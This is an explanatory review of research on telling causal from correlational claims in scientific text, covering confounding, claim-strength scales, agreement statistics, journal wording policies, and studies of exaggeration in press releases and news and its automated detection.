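# Can language models reliably distinguish causal claims from correlational ones in text?

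## What it means to tell a causal claim from a correlational one

A correlational claim is that two things vary together, while a causal claim is that changing one of them changes the other. "People who own more books live longer" is correlational, whereas "Owning books lengthens life" is causal, and only the causal claim is a reason to buy books for one's health. Research papers, press releases and news stories contain both kinds, often about the same finding. Many people now use large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text) to read and summarise such writing, so it matters whether the models preserve the distinction.

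### Association, causation and study design

Two things are associated when knowing one helps predict the other. Statisticians sometimes reserve "correlation" for a particular measure of association, but papers on causal language mostly use the two words as synonyms.

Two things can be associated even if neither causes the other. Suppose researchers follow 2,000 adults for ten years and record who drinks coffee and who has a stroke. Half of the adults exercise, which cuts their risk of stroke from 6% to 2%. In this invented population, coffee has no effect on stroke risk. Exercisers tend to stop for coffee after training, so 800 of the 1,000 exercisers drink it, compared with 200 of the 1,000 who don't exercise.

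| | Coffee drinkers | Strokes among them | Non-drinkers | Strokes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 800 | 16 (2%) | 200 | 4 (2%) |
| No exercise | 200 | 12 (6%) | 800 | 48 (6%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 28 (2.8%) | 1,000 | 52 (5.2%) |

Coffee drinkers had just over half as many strokes as non-drinkers, but within each row coffee made no difference. Exercise is the confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome.

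The invented study is observational because the researchers recorded who drank coffee rather than deciding who would. In a randomised trial, they would toss a coin to decide whether each person drank coffee. Each group of 1,000 would then contain about 500 exercisers and 500 others, and each would have about 40 strokes (10 plus 30), so the gap would disappear. Randomising also balances the factors nobody thought to measure, apart from chance differences. Researchers with observational data can instead adjust for exercise by comparing people within each row of the table, but they can adjust only for what they recorded. Besides confounding, early illness may put people off coffee (reverse causation), or the study may have enrolled an unusual set of coffee drinkers (selection bias).

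Randomised trials are not the only studies that can support a causal claim. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for causal reasoning, counts several other designs as valid. These include natural experiments, where an outside event sorts people almost as a lottery would, and regression discontinuity, which compares people just either side of a cut-off. Journals and researchers disagree about when causal language is acceptable in print. The medical journal *JAMA* allows it only for randomised trials, according to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of studies of risk factors. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, call the belief behind such rules common but inaccurate. A model that has merely learned to label a claim causal if it comes from a trial,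 and non-causal otherwise, has therefore learned a convention about wording and will sometimes be wrong about the evidence.

### Three tasks that are easy to run together

Take the finding from the invented study as its authors might report it: "Over ten years, coffee drinkers had fewer strokes than non-drinkers."

*Reading the wording* means deciding from a sentence alone whether its claim is causal or correlational. The sentence about coffee is correlational because it compares two groups without stating that coffee has an effect.

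*Judging the warrant* means deciding whether the study supports a causal claim, such as "coffee prevents strokes". This requires a description of the study and some thought about what else could have produced the result. Here the study does not support the claim, because nobody was assigned to drink coffee, and exercise could explain the gap. Geng and colleagues count a refusal as good only if the model identifies the threat to the inference, asks for the missing information that would settle the matter, and declines to endorse the claim until it has that information. They give no credit for saying only that more research is needed.

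*Keeping the strength* is the task of retelling a finding without changing the kind of claim it makes. If a study found only a correlation between coffee and stroke, a summary can say "Coffee drinkers had about half as many strokes," but "Coffee halves the risk of stroke" would be a causal exaggeration, a retelling that makes a stronger claim than its source. Understating a finding is also an error. If a good trial had shown that coffee reduced strokes, a summary saying that coffee "is associated with" fewer strokes would leave out the causal conclusion the trial was run to establish.

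A model that succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at the others. A classifier that sees only single sentences can correctly label "coffee reduced strokes" as causal without any information about whether the claim came from a trial or a survey. *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies* (Wang and Yu, 2025) applied such a classifier to more than 80,000 abstracts and lists as a limitation that its analysis does not assess the strength of the evidence. A chatbot might explain confounding correctly when asked, then write "Coffee protects against stroke" when the same person wants a headline.

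When a source overclaims, a summary can be faithful to the text but not to the evidence. If the report of the coffee survey had included the sentence "coffee prevents strokes", a summary that repeated it would preserve the claim's strength exactly, but the data would not support the claim. Faithfulness to the text and faithfulness to the evidence therefore need separate scores.

Geng and colleagues describe model responses that correctly point out confounding or selection bias but then conclude that the causal claim is probably true anyway. They call this the Detection–Correction Gap. Because of it, a test that only checks whether a model mentions the flaw will overstate how well the model distinguishes causal claims from correlational ones.

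### A scale of claim strength

Causal and correlational claims are two ends of a range. *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2019) sorts sentences from medical abstracts into four levels, and its scheme has become a common standard. The definitions and cue words below follow that paper, and the examples again use the coffee study.

| Level | What the sentence does | Typical cues | Example |
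|---|---|---|---|
| No relationship | Mentions no correlation or causation | none | "Future studies should record how people brew their coffee." |
| Correlational | Describes an association without stating a cause | associated with, predictor, at high risk of | "Coffee drinking was associated with fewer strokes." |
| Conditional causal | States a cause, with an element of doubt | may, might, appear to, probably, plus a causal verb | "Coffee may reduce the risk of stroke." |
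| Direct causal | States that one thing alters the other | increase, reduce, lead to, effective in | "Coffee reduces the risk of stroke." |

Claims are graded on this scale only by their wording, so "smoking causes lung cancer" and "crystals cure lung cancer" sit on the same level, whether or not they are true. The size of an effect doesn't change the level either, so "very strongly associated with" is still correlational. A hedge alone does not make a sentence conditional causal, since "may be associated with" expresses doubt but has no causal verb.

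The four levels simplify earlier schemes, including the seven-point scale in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). That scale has separate categories for explicit statements of no relation, for "can cause", and for wording the coders considered ambiguous. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024) applies the four labels outside medicine, to headlines that language models write. A correlational example includes the phrase "A Surprising Link Revealed!"

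### Wording that resists the scale

The classification of a phrase such as "linked to" depends on the coder. Sumner and colleagues treat it as ambiguous, ranking "drinking wine linked to cancer risk" above "associated with" and below "might increase", while Wang and Yu count "linked with" as plainly correlational. *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) found that people distinguished "increases" from "can increase", but did not consistently distinguish "might cause" from "linked" or "associated with". Wang and Yu cite such findings as their reason for merging the conditional causal and correlational levels. Merging them is sensible for studying readers, but it would hide a real change if a summary turned "is associated with" into "may cause".

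"Predicts" has a technical meaning that doesn't imply causation. A falling barometer, for example, predicts rain but doesn't cause it. Yu and colleagues therefore treat "predictor" as a correlational cue. But in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023) point out that psychologists often report that early skills "predict" later achievement and then recommend improving early skills, which makes sense only if the relation is causal. "Risk factor" is used in much the same two ways.

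The word "effect" often signals a causal claim, but it also appears in text that makes none. A sentence saying that a team "studied the effect of coffee on stroke" reports the question without giving an answer, and "effect size" is a standard statistical term for the magnitude of a difference, whatever caused it. A program that relies on cue words will mistake both for causal claims.

"Reduces risk" is a direct causal claim, while "had a reduced risk" only compares groups. Yu and colleagues label a sentence saying that taller men "have an elevated risk" of one cancer as correlational. Haber and colleagues similarly note that "lower" can describe a difference (people with X had lower Y) or an action (X lowered Y). Grammar determines whether these claims are causal, so a summariser can turn a correlational claim into a causal one just by trimming a few words.

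Readers often infer causation from "associated with", the phrase that style guides recommend for correlations. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, showed people sentences about made-up things, such as "Themaglin is associated with an increased risk of Pneuben", and asked which caused which. With nonsense names, 87% of the answers had the first causing the second. Most people still chose that reading when they could answer instead that a third factor explained both. Researchers also read causation into such wording. In the study by Haber and colleagues, just over half of the raters saw at least some causal implication in the word "associate". A reader may therefore come away with a causal belief even when a model has classified a sentence correctly by the scale or copied it faithfully.

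### Scoring a system

Suppose people have labelled 100 sentences and found 10 direct causal claims among them. A system flags 12 sentences as direct causal, 6 of them correctly. It also correctly leaves 84 sentences unflagged, so its accuracy is 90%. A system that never flags anything would also score 90%.

*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are right: 6 of 12, or 0.50. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the system found: 6 of 10, or 0.60. The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean,

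F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.55.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A system that flagged only one sentence, correctly, would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average is also 0.55, but the F1 score is 0.18. With four levels, researchers usually compute an F1 score for each and average them with equal weight, which is called the macro-F1, so that a common level doesn't count more than a rare one.

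*Kappa* addresses a different problem, namely that two raters will agree on some sentences by luck. It compares the agreement observed with the agreement expected if each rater had handed out labels at random, at their usual rates:

kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

In the example, people label 10% of sentences causal and the system labels 12% causal. Expected agreement is 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.804, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) ÷ 0.196, or about 0.49. The system that never flags anything has a kappa of exactly 0. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of two obstetricians who agree on 17 of 20 fetal heart traces. Their raw agreement is lower, at 85%, but their kappa is higher, at 0.69, because abnormal traces are common enough in that sample to reduce the agreement expected by chance.

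Kappa measures how much two people agree, but they can agree and both be wrong. It still matters for judging models because the "right answers" in a test are human labels. If careful people often disagree about a kind of sentence, a model's score on it depends partly on whose labels the testers used.

### What "reliably" could mean

The main result reported is usually average accuracy over a test set, which depends heavily on what the testers put in the set. Suppose a checker catches 90% of causal exaggerations and wrongly flags 10% of faithful summaries. On 1,000 summaries of which 500 exaggerate, it raises 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 0.90. If only 50 of the 1,000 exaggerate, the same checker raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, and precision falls to 0.32. Someone who cares about rare cases needs separate figures for them, from a test set where they occur about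 as often as they do in practice.

A model judging whether a causal claim is warranted can make two kinds of mistake: rejecting a valid claim or accepting an invalid one. Geng and colleagues report performance on valid and invalid claims separately, as Utility (accepting valid ones) and Safety (rejecting invalid ones). A model that answers "correlation is not causation" to everything would have perfect Safety and no Utility, so it would score perfectly on any test made up only of invalid claims.

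Reliability can also mean stability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) rather than causal language, but their measures apply to both. One is accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so a system that falls from 90% to 72% when requests are rephrased scores 0.80. Another measures consistency across repeated runs of the same task. A system gets the top score if it always succeeds or always fails, and zero if it succeeds half the time. Consistent failures score well because users can learn where to expect them. If a model always misreads "linked to", users can check its output wherever that phrase appears, but if it errs at random at the same rate, they have to check everything. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability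 had brought only small improvements in reliability.

Rewording a claim can change its strength, so a model's label shouldn't always stay the same. Replacing "is associated with" with "goes along with" should leave the label unchanged, but replacing it with "leads to" should change it. A model that gave both rewordings the same label would be consistent but would get one of them wrong.

Finally, a user may disagree with the model's judgement. Geng and colleagues pair neutral and pressured versions of the same case and measure a Bad Flip Rate, which is how often a correct judgement becomes incorrect under this pressure. A model should reconsider if the user adds relevant information, such as that the researchers in the coffee study drew lots to decide who drank coffee. But if the user only says that they are a cardiologist and the effect is obvious, the right answer stays the same, because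 they have added nothing about how the study was done.

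## How human raters judge causal language in research papers

Testers score models against human labels, so it matters how people choose those labels. The most detailed evidence comes from Haber and colleagues, whose 48 reviewers read 1,170 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in 18 prominent health journals, 65 from each. Each article studied one main exposure (such as a drug or a habit) and one main outcome, and none was a randomised trial. The reviewers also read 105 such trials for comparison.

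### How strongly health papers imply causation

For each article, a reviewer picked out the linking sentence, which connects the exposure to the outcome and usually appears in the abstract's conclusions. The reviewer then rated how strongly it implied that the authors had identified a causal relationship. If the abstract also told readers what to do with the finding, beyond calling for more research, the reviewer rated how much that advice depended on the relationship being causal.

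Two reviewers rated each article independently. A third, the arbitrator, read the article and both reviews, then set the final rating and could overrule both reviewers. All 48 raters had relevant graduate education, and 27 listed epidemiology as a main field. They received an hour of instruction and some practice articles, and they discussed ambiguous kinds of wording online as they worked.

| Rating | Causation in the linking sentence | Linking sentences (1,170 abstracts) | Action recommendations (400 abstracts) |
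|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not implied in any way | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Weak | Possibly implied | 34.2% | 19.0% |
| Moderate | Mostly implied | 33.2% | 42.8% |
| Strong | Clearly implied | 18.7% | 33.0% |

Just over half of the linking sentences implied causation moderately or strongly, yet explicitly causal words were rare. "Associate" was the main linking word in 45.7% of abstracts, "increase" in 6.1%, and "cause" in only nine articles. The vocabulary did not separate trials from other studies either. "Associate" was also the most common linking word in trials, with 16 of the 105 trial abstracts, just ahead of "reduce" with 14.

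Afterwards, 47 of the reviewers rated the linking words by themselves, and only "cause" came close to consensus. Just over half of them saw some causal implication in "associate", but 78.6% of the linking sentences that contained it were rated as having at least a weak one. The rest of the sentence evidently adds causal meaning that a list of words won't capture.

The recommendations column shows that an abstract's advice can also imply causation more strongly than the sentence reporting its finding. Suppose an abstract says, "Coffee drinking was associated with fewer strokes. Doctors should encourage their patients to drink it." The first sentence is correlational, but the advice makes sense only if coffee prevents strokes. Among the 400 abstracts that gave advice, the advice implied causation more strongly than the sentence reporting the finding in 44.5% and less strongly in 15.3%. A program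 that checks only that sentence would classify many of these abstracts as cautious.

The reviewers read a third of the articles in full and found further signs of causal interest. Of these, four in five discussed a theory of how the exposure might affect the outcome, and 68.7% mentioned confounding, which matters only if the question is causal. Only 3.8% set out a formal causal model, and about a quarter included a disclaimer about causality.

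Haber and colleagues did not assess the strength of the evidence in these papers, so their figures don't measure how often papers overclaim. Their sample also left out studies that screen many exposures at once, where terms such as "risk factor" and "predictor" fit best.

### Abstracts that change their claim halfway

A paper can also use causal language in one place and correlational language in another. Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, looked for this in 60 studies that followed people over time, published in the medical journal *The BMJ* in 2018. Two reviewers judged each part of every abstract, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 29 abstracts (48%) consistently causal, 19 (32%) consistently non-causal and 12 (20%) inconsistent.

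In nine of the 12 inconsistent abstracts, the stated objective was to examine an association, but the conclusion made a causal claim or urged action. The other three stated a causal objective but concluded only that there was an association, and their authors explained in the full texts that they were worried about confounders they had not dealt with. Olarte Parra and colleagues had access to the original submissions and found that 11 of the 12 abstracts were already inconsistent before peer review.

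Of the 19 abstracts that had looked non-causal, 11 came from papers that used methods designed for causal questions or discussed matters, such as biological plausibility, that suggest a causal aim. Raters who see only the abstracts would call these papers non-causal, but might label them differently after reading the full text. Test sets built from single sentences remove even more of this context.

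Sargeant, O'Connor and colleagues (2022), in *Watch your language*, studied causal language in veterinary research with a method that relies less on the reader's impression. They worked from checklists of causal and non-causal terms and recorded a term only if the authors used it about their own hypotheses. Of 200 observational studies, 172 (86%) used causal wording. That is far above the half that Haber and colleagues rated moderate or strong, but the two figures measure different things, since one causal verb anywhere in a veterinary paper was enough for it to count. In the titles and abstracts, excluding the statement of objectives, 79 of the 200 papers used causal wording, and 69 of those never softened it with a word such as "may".

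The checklists conflict on whether "risk factor" is causal. Sargeant and colleagues list it as non-causal in their veterinary checklist, whereas Olarte Parra and colleagues put it among the terms that can suggest causation in context. The reviewers in the study by Haber and colleagues ranked it next to "increase" in causal strength, well above "predict" and "associate". A model that labels "poor sleep is a risk factor for stroke" as correlational would therefore be right by the veterinary list and quite possibly wrong by the other two sources.

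### Is causal wording in an observational study a mistake?

All these ratings concern what the papers say. Whether an observational study may say it is a separate matter, and researchers are divided.

One side reserves causal wording for randomised trials. *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies* (Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo, 2024) quotes *JAMA*'s instructions to authors, which limit even the words "effect" and "efficacy" to trials and prescribe "association" or "correlation" for everything else. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also disallows causal language in observational studies, according to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*. A manuscript editor describes constantly having to cut cause-and-effect wording from observational papers in AMA Style Insider's *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals*.

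There is a reasonable case for banning causal language in studies without randomisation. In these studies, authors usually have to assume that no important confounders remain, which their data can't confirm. Sargeant and colleagues, who do not support a total ban, point out that readers may lack the expertise to understand the caveats and may take a causal phrase at face value. A rule based on study design also spares editors from judging the assumptions of every paper.

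The other side argues that authors should state a causal aim openly and defend it. Sargeant and colleagues cite the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's view that an explicit causal objective makes the research question less ambiguous and saves authors from contrived wording. Dahabreh and *JAMA*'s editor in chief, Bibbins-Domingo, develop the argument at length.

Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo argue, in part, that the ban protects weak studies from criticism. If the coffee researchers say they have reported only an association, a critic who brings up exercise has little to object to, because the association is real. Exercise undermines the study only if the study is meant to show what coffee does. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo also object to letting one design feature determine whether a paper may use causal language. A trial in which many participants drop out may be poor evidence of an effect, yet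 the rule still allows the word "effect" in its report.

They propose that authors, reviewers and readers work through six questions:

1. What is the causal question?
2. What quantity would answer it, if it were known?
3. What is the study design?
4. What causal assumptions do the authors make?
5. How can the data answer the question, in principle and in practice?
6. Is a causal interpretation tenable?

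The resulting claim is conditional, and for the coffee study it might read, "If we have accounted for everything that influences both coffee drinking and stroke, coffee lowers the risk by this amount." A reader who knows that the researchers never recorded exercise can see which part of the claim fails. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo add that their framework does not imply that all, or even most, observational studies deserve a causal reading, and that the last question always requires some subjective judgement.

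Both sides accept that confounding is a serious threat, but they disagree about whether a paper's wording should follow its design or its assumptions. If the ban is meant to stop readers from inferring causation, the results from Haber and colleagues count against it, because even trained readers often infer causation from "associated with". Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues similarly found that ambiguous wording in abstracts did not lead people to rate policy recommendations as less well supported. But neither result shows that readers would draw better conclusions from openly causal papers. Such papers also need reviewers who understand causal methods, and Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo acknowledge that journals would have to retain enough of them.

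Practice has started to shift. In September 2025 *JAMA* published the TARGET statement, which gives reporting guidance for observational studies that estimate causal effects by imitating a hypothetical trial (CAUSALab, *TARGET 2025 Guidelines Published in JAMA*). Feeney, Islam and Kurth write in a 2026 editorial, *Guiding causal inference research in general medical journals*, that *The BMJ* is one of a few journals that now decide on causal wording case by case. They endorse a guidance paper by Labrecque and Kezios in *The BMJ*, *How and when to use causal and associational language* (2026). In their summary, researchers with a causal question should report an estimated causal effect and the assumptions behind it, rather than focus on associations, which don't answer the question. "Associated with" can therefore be the wrong wording for a study that asks a causal question.

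Journals' wording rules can also make causal evidence look correlational. *Causation is not correlation*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, complains that many medical journals require non-causal wording for new analyses of old randomised trials. Its examples of what such analyses can establish include work on the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned eligibility for the public insurance programme Medicaid. A model that treats "association" as a sign of an observational study will misjudge papers like these.

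### One set of papers, several error rates

In the veterinary sample, the error rate depends heavily on the standard used. Under a trial-only rule, all 172 papers with causal wording are in error, or 86% of the 200. Sargeant and colleagues are more lenient, accepting that causal wording might be appropriate if a paper names a particular exposure and outcome of interest. Of the 48 papers that did so, 44 used causal wording, which leaves 128 papers (64%) in error.

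They admit that this test is too generous, because a proper causal analysis also needs a reasoned choice of confounders to adjust for. Researchers often show that reasoning in a causal diagram, a drawing of which factors influence which. Only one of the 200 papers had both a diagram and a named exposure and outcome. If both are required, at least 171 papers are in error.

Suppose a model is asked to flag unjustified causal wording in these papers and flags all 172. The same output has a precision of 1.0 under the trial-only rule and 0.74 (128 ÷ 172) under the lenient one. Neither figure includes the opposite mistake, which is hiding a causal aim or result behind non-causal wording. Olarte Parra and colleagues borrow terms from statistics and call this a *type II error*, while a *type I error* is claiming a causal effect that does not exist. A benchmark that penalises only type I errors favours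 one side of the dispute.

This problem affects judgments about wording less, because they don't depend on the study behind the sentence. But if a tester asks a model whether a study justifies a causal sentence, the tester has to specify the standard for justification before anyone can score the answer.

### How often raters agree, and the ceiling this sets

Agreement was low even on what the wording implied. In the study by Haber and colleagues, the two independent reviewers gave a linking sentence the same rating in 35.1% of cases. They were one step apart in 41.2%, two steps apart in 19.9% and three steps apart in 3.8%, where one reviewer saw no causal implication and the other a strong one. Random ratings in the same proportions as the final results would have matched about 28% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, was 0.29, where 0 is chance and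 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scale, since there is little difference between a sentence that "might" imply causation and one that "mostly" does. Reviewers also reported trouble with null findings. "Coffee had no effect on stroke" reports no difference but is still a causal claim. Prior beliefs may also play a part. Stovitz, Shrier and colleagues (2026) found in *Communicating research findings* that how causal a claim seemed to people was related to what they already believed about the two variables. Haber and colleagues treat the disagreement as a finding in its own right, because trained people interpret the same words differently.

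Raters agreed much more on the action recommendations, with an alpha of 0.70 and identical ratings in 67.6% of cases. Most abstracts contained no recommendation, though, so raters were often agreeing that there was none.

These figures limit what any model could score. If a test takes each label from one randomly chosen reviewer, a model that behaved just like another reviewer would be right about 35% of the time. A model can do better by giving each sentence the label that reviewers would choose most often. For example, if 60% of reviewers would call a sentence weak and 40% moderate, two random reviewers agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a model that answers "weak" is right 60% of the time.

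How much a model can gain this way depends on how reviewers' ratings are distributed. With four ratings and average agreement of 35.1%, the best achievable accuracy is between 35.1% and 52.5%. It is 52.5% if, on every sentence, 52.5% of reviewers choose one rating and the rest divide equally among the other three (0.525² + 3 × 0.158² ≈ 0.351). It is 35.1% if reviewers always divide equally among whichever ratings they use. Even a perfect model would therefore get at most 52.5% of these labels right, and a score of 90% would suggest a fault in the test.

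Test builders usually avoid this by settling on one agreed label per sentence, as the arbitrators did. That raises the highest score a model can reach, because it can learn the habits of the people who settled the labels. The score then measures agreement with that panel, and a different panel might have decided differently. Each article in the study had only one arbitrator, so we don't know how often a second would have given the same rating. Automated counts, such as the one covering more than 90,000 abstracts in *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (Wang and Yu, 2025), also depend on the labelers' judgments if the program learned from human labels.

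The highest accuracy we can expect from a model also depends on the wording. Almost everyone agrees about "cause", so a model that gets it wrong has made a real error. Trained readers disagree about "associate", which links exposure and outcome in nearly half of the abstracts, so a model that departs from the official label there may do no worse than a second epidemiologist. A fair test compares the model's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with one another on the same sentences. By that measure, 50% accuracy on the ratings by Haber and colleagues would be impressive, while 80% on sentences where people agree 95% of the time would be poor.

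## Comparisons of research papers with press releases and news

Coders can compare a press release or news story with the research paper it describes without settling the dispute over what observational studies may claim. They check only whether the release or story makes a stronger claim than the paper. This measures whether the writers kept the strength of the paper's claim, but not whether the evidence supported that claim.

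### Hand-coded papers, releases and news

Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, together with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. Each release, with its paper and news stories, took three to four hours to code. Coders looked for the strongest statement in each paper's abstract and discussion. For releases and news stories, they used the title and first two sentences, because nearly all of them put the main claim first. They placed each statement on their seven-point scale and counted a release or story as exaggerated if its statement ranked higher than the paper's.

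The analysis of causal claims covered only the 182 releases about observational studies, and 33% of these made a stronger claim than the paper. Two people independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. They agreed much more than the reviewers in the study by Haber and colleagues, probably because they followed a detailed protocol instead of reporting how causal a sentence seemed to them.

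Of the 182 releases, 95 led to news coverage, for a total of 261 stories. When the release exaggerated the finding, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. These rates imply about 75 exaggerated stories after exaggerated releases and about 30 after the others, so roughly 70% of exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from the same universities in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every set. The results for causal claims were very similar.

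| | 2011 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases about observational studies | 182 | 154 |
| Releases with a stronger claim than the paper | 33% | 27% |
| News stories with a stronger claim than the paper | 39% | 49% |
| Exaggerated stories, after an exaggerated release | 81% | 82% |
| Exaggerated stories, after any other release | 18% | 16% |

Both teams also coded health advice, but the link between press releases and news did not replicate for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice is the reason. If a study links chocolate to less disease, a press officer may sensibly add a warning not to eat too much of it, but that warning counts as exaggerated advice if it isn't in the paper.

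The exaggeration rate also depends on the scale. When Adams, Sumner and colleagues merged the levels that readers confused, such as "associated with" and "linked to", the rate for the 2011 releases fell from 33% to 19%.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, used the merged scale and excluded papers that already made causal claims. Among releases for the remaining papers, 28% overstated the finding in the first half of 2014 and 13% in the first half of 2015. The original study came out between those periods and attracted wide attention, but Bratton, Adams and colleagues caution that chance or other changes could explain the drop. An estimated 40% of the 168 papers based on observational data already made causal claims, and a release that copied one of those claims would not count as an overstatement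 in any comparison of this kind.

### Do press releases cause exaggeration in the news?

The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news is a correlation, as both teams point out. Some findings may be tempting to exaggerate, so press officers and journalists may do it independently. The subject of the paper would then be a confounder. Ruling this out requires an experiment that randomly varies the wording of releases.

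Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran such a trial with nine UK press offices and 312 releases. For each release, they drew lots to decide which changes to suggest before it went out:

- matching the headline and main claim to the study design, with cautious wording for observational studies and direct causal wording for experiments
- adding a sentence about whether the design allows a causal conclusion
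- both of these
- neither, in which case they suggested an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage"

The press offices could reject the suggestions. Researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which suggestion each release had received.

When the team had tried to match a release's wording to its evidence, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% otherwise. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference for the stories' main claims (62% against 60%) was not. The gaps were much larger when the team grouped releases by whether their final wording matched the evidence, with 60% against 32% for headlines and 67% against 39% for main claims. But that comparison ignores the random assignment, so confounding could again explain these gaps.

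The trial was unlikely to show a large effect, because many press offices were already writing cautiously before they received any suggestions. Among observational studies, 76% of release headlines were cautious when the team had tried to intervene and 70% when it had not. News headlines about these studies were cautious 56% of the time after a cautious release headline and 23% of the time after a stronger one. Even if the whole 33-point gap were causal, making another 6% of releases cautious would shift news headlines by only about 2 points (0.06 × 33). The trial's small effect is therefore compatible with releases strongly influencing news, but it doesn't establish that they do.

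The improvement in headlines came from the releases assigned both the rewording and an explicit caveat, where 62% of news headlines matched the evidence. With the rewording alone, 49% of headlines matched, slightly below the control group's 52%. The trial was too small to compare the four groups reliably, so it remains unclear whether rewording a claim is enough without a caveat. More cautious claims did not seem to reduce publicity, since 55% of releases got news coverage whether or not the team had tried to align their claims with the evidence.

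### Counting exaggeration with software

Hand coding is too slow to track exaggeration over many years. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, automated it in five steps:

1. They collected 64,177 releases from EurekAlert!, a site that distributes science press releases, and linked them to the papers they described.
2. A program trained on 50,000 abstracts picked out the observational studies. They kept the papers whose abstracts had a separate conclusion section, which left 16,431 pairs from 2008 to 2020.
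3. Classifiers that read one sentence at a time gave a claim strength to each sentence of the abstract's conclusion and to the release's headline and first two sentences.
4. They kept a pair if the paper's conclusion contained a correlational claim and no causal one, not even a conditional one. This left 6,244 pairs.
5. A release counted as exaggerated if its headline was direct causal. If the headline made no claim, the release counted if at least one of its first two sentences was direct causal and the other was either direct causal or made no claim.

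By this rule, 1,391 releases (22%) exaggerated. The rate fell slowly after 2010. It was 25.3% for universities and 16.7% for journal publishers. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) had found a similar ratio by hand in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*.

The 22% and the earlier 33% measure different things. Sumner and colleagues counted any step up their scale, from any starting point. Yu and colleagues counted only jumps from purely correlational conclusions to direct causal claims, and they excluded every paper with a causal conclusion from the denominator.

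Their rule is designed to exclude milder cases. It does not count a release that changes "may reduce" to "reduces", or "is associated with" to "may reduce", or one that has a causal opening sentence under a correlational headline. Only about a third of papers have the kind of abstract the method needs, and the available links covered fewer than half of the releases on EurekAlert!. The rate of exaggeration may be different in the papers and releases left out.

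The pairing can also produce false alarms, because it matches whole documents rather than individual claims. A paper on coffee might report one result about strokes and another about sleep, and the program doesn't check that the headline and the conclusion concern the same result. The program also doesn't read the paper's discussion section, which the human coders did read. If a press release repeated a causal claim from that section, the program would wrongly attribute the claim to the release.

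A program can estimate the rate of exaggeration about right even if many of its individual classifications are wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 press releases exaggerate, and that a program flags 180 of them but also flags 40 faithful ones. Its estimated rate is 22%, close to the true 20%, but nearly one in five of the releases it flags is faithful. To measure how often such a program is right about individual releases, researchers need pairs of papers and releases that people have already labelled.

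### The paired exaggeration task

*Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) presents a test in which a program receives one sentence with a paper's main finding and one with the press release's version. The program must decide whether the release downplays the finding, keeps its strength or exaggerates it. *Determining the Credibility of Science Communication* (Augenstein, 2021) gives an example about rock paper scissors. The abstract states that one player's rock or scissors gesture "was predictive of" imitation by the other. The release says that players subconsciously copy each other, "significantly increasing the chance of the game ending in a draw".

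The labels came from the hand-coded studies by Sumner and colleagues and Bratton and colleagues. Those datasets mostly contained paraphrases, so Wright and Augenstein went back to the abstracts and press releases and recovered the original sentences for 663 pairs. The press release kept the strength of the abstract's claim in 406 pairs, exaggerated it in 144 and downplayed it in 113. Press releases therefore weakened claims almost as often as they strengthened them. Wright and Augenstein used 100 pairs for training and 563 for testing.

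They compared two ways of doing the task. A program can learn from labelled pairs of sentences and judge each new pair directly, or it can learn to grade the claim strength of single sentences and then compare the grades of the two sentences in a pair. The training sentences for grading don't have to come in pairs and are much easier to find.

A hundred labelled pairs is very little to learn from, so Wright and Augenstein used pattern-exploiting training, which turns the task into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. One template presents the paper's claim as what "academic literature claims" and the press release's as what "popular media claims", then ends with "The media claims are" and a blank. They take "hypothetical" to mean that the release downplays the finding, "identical" that it keeps the same strength, and "mistaken" that it exaggerates. The language model has already learned from ordinary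 text how such words are used, so it needs fewer labelled examples.

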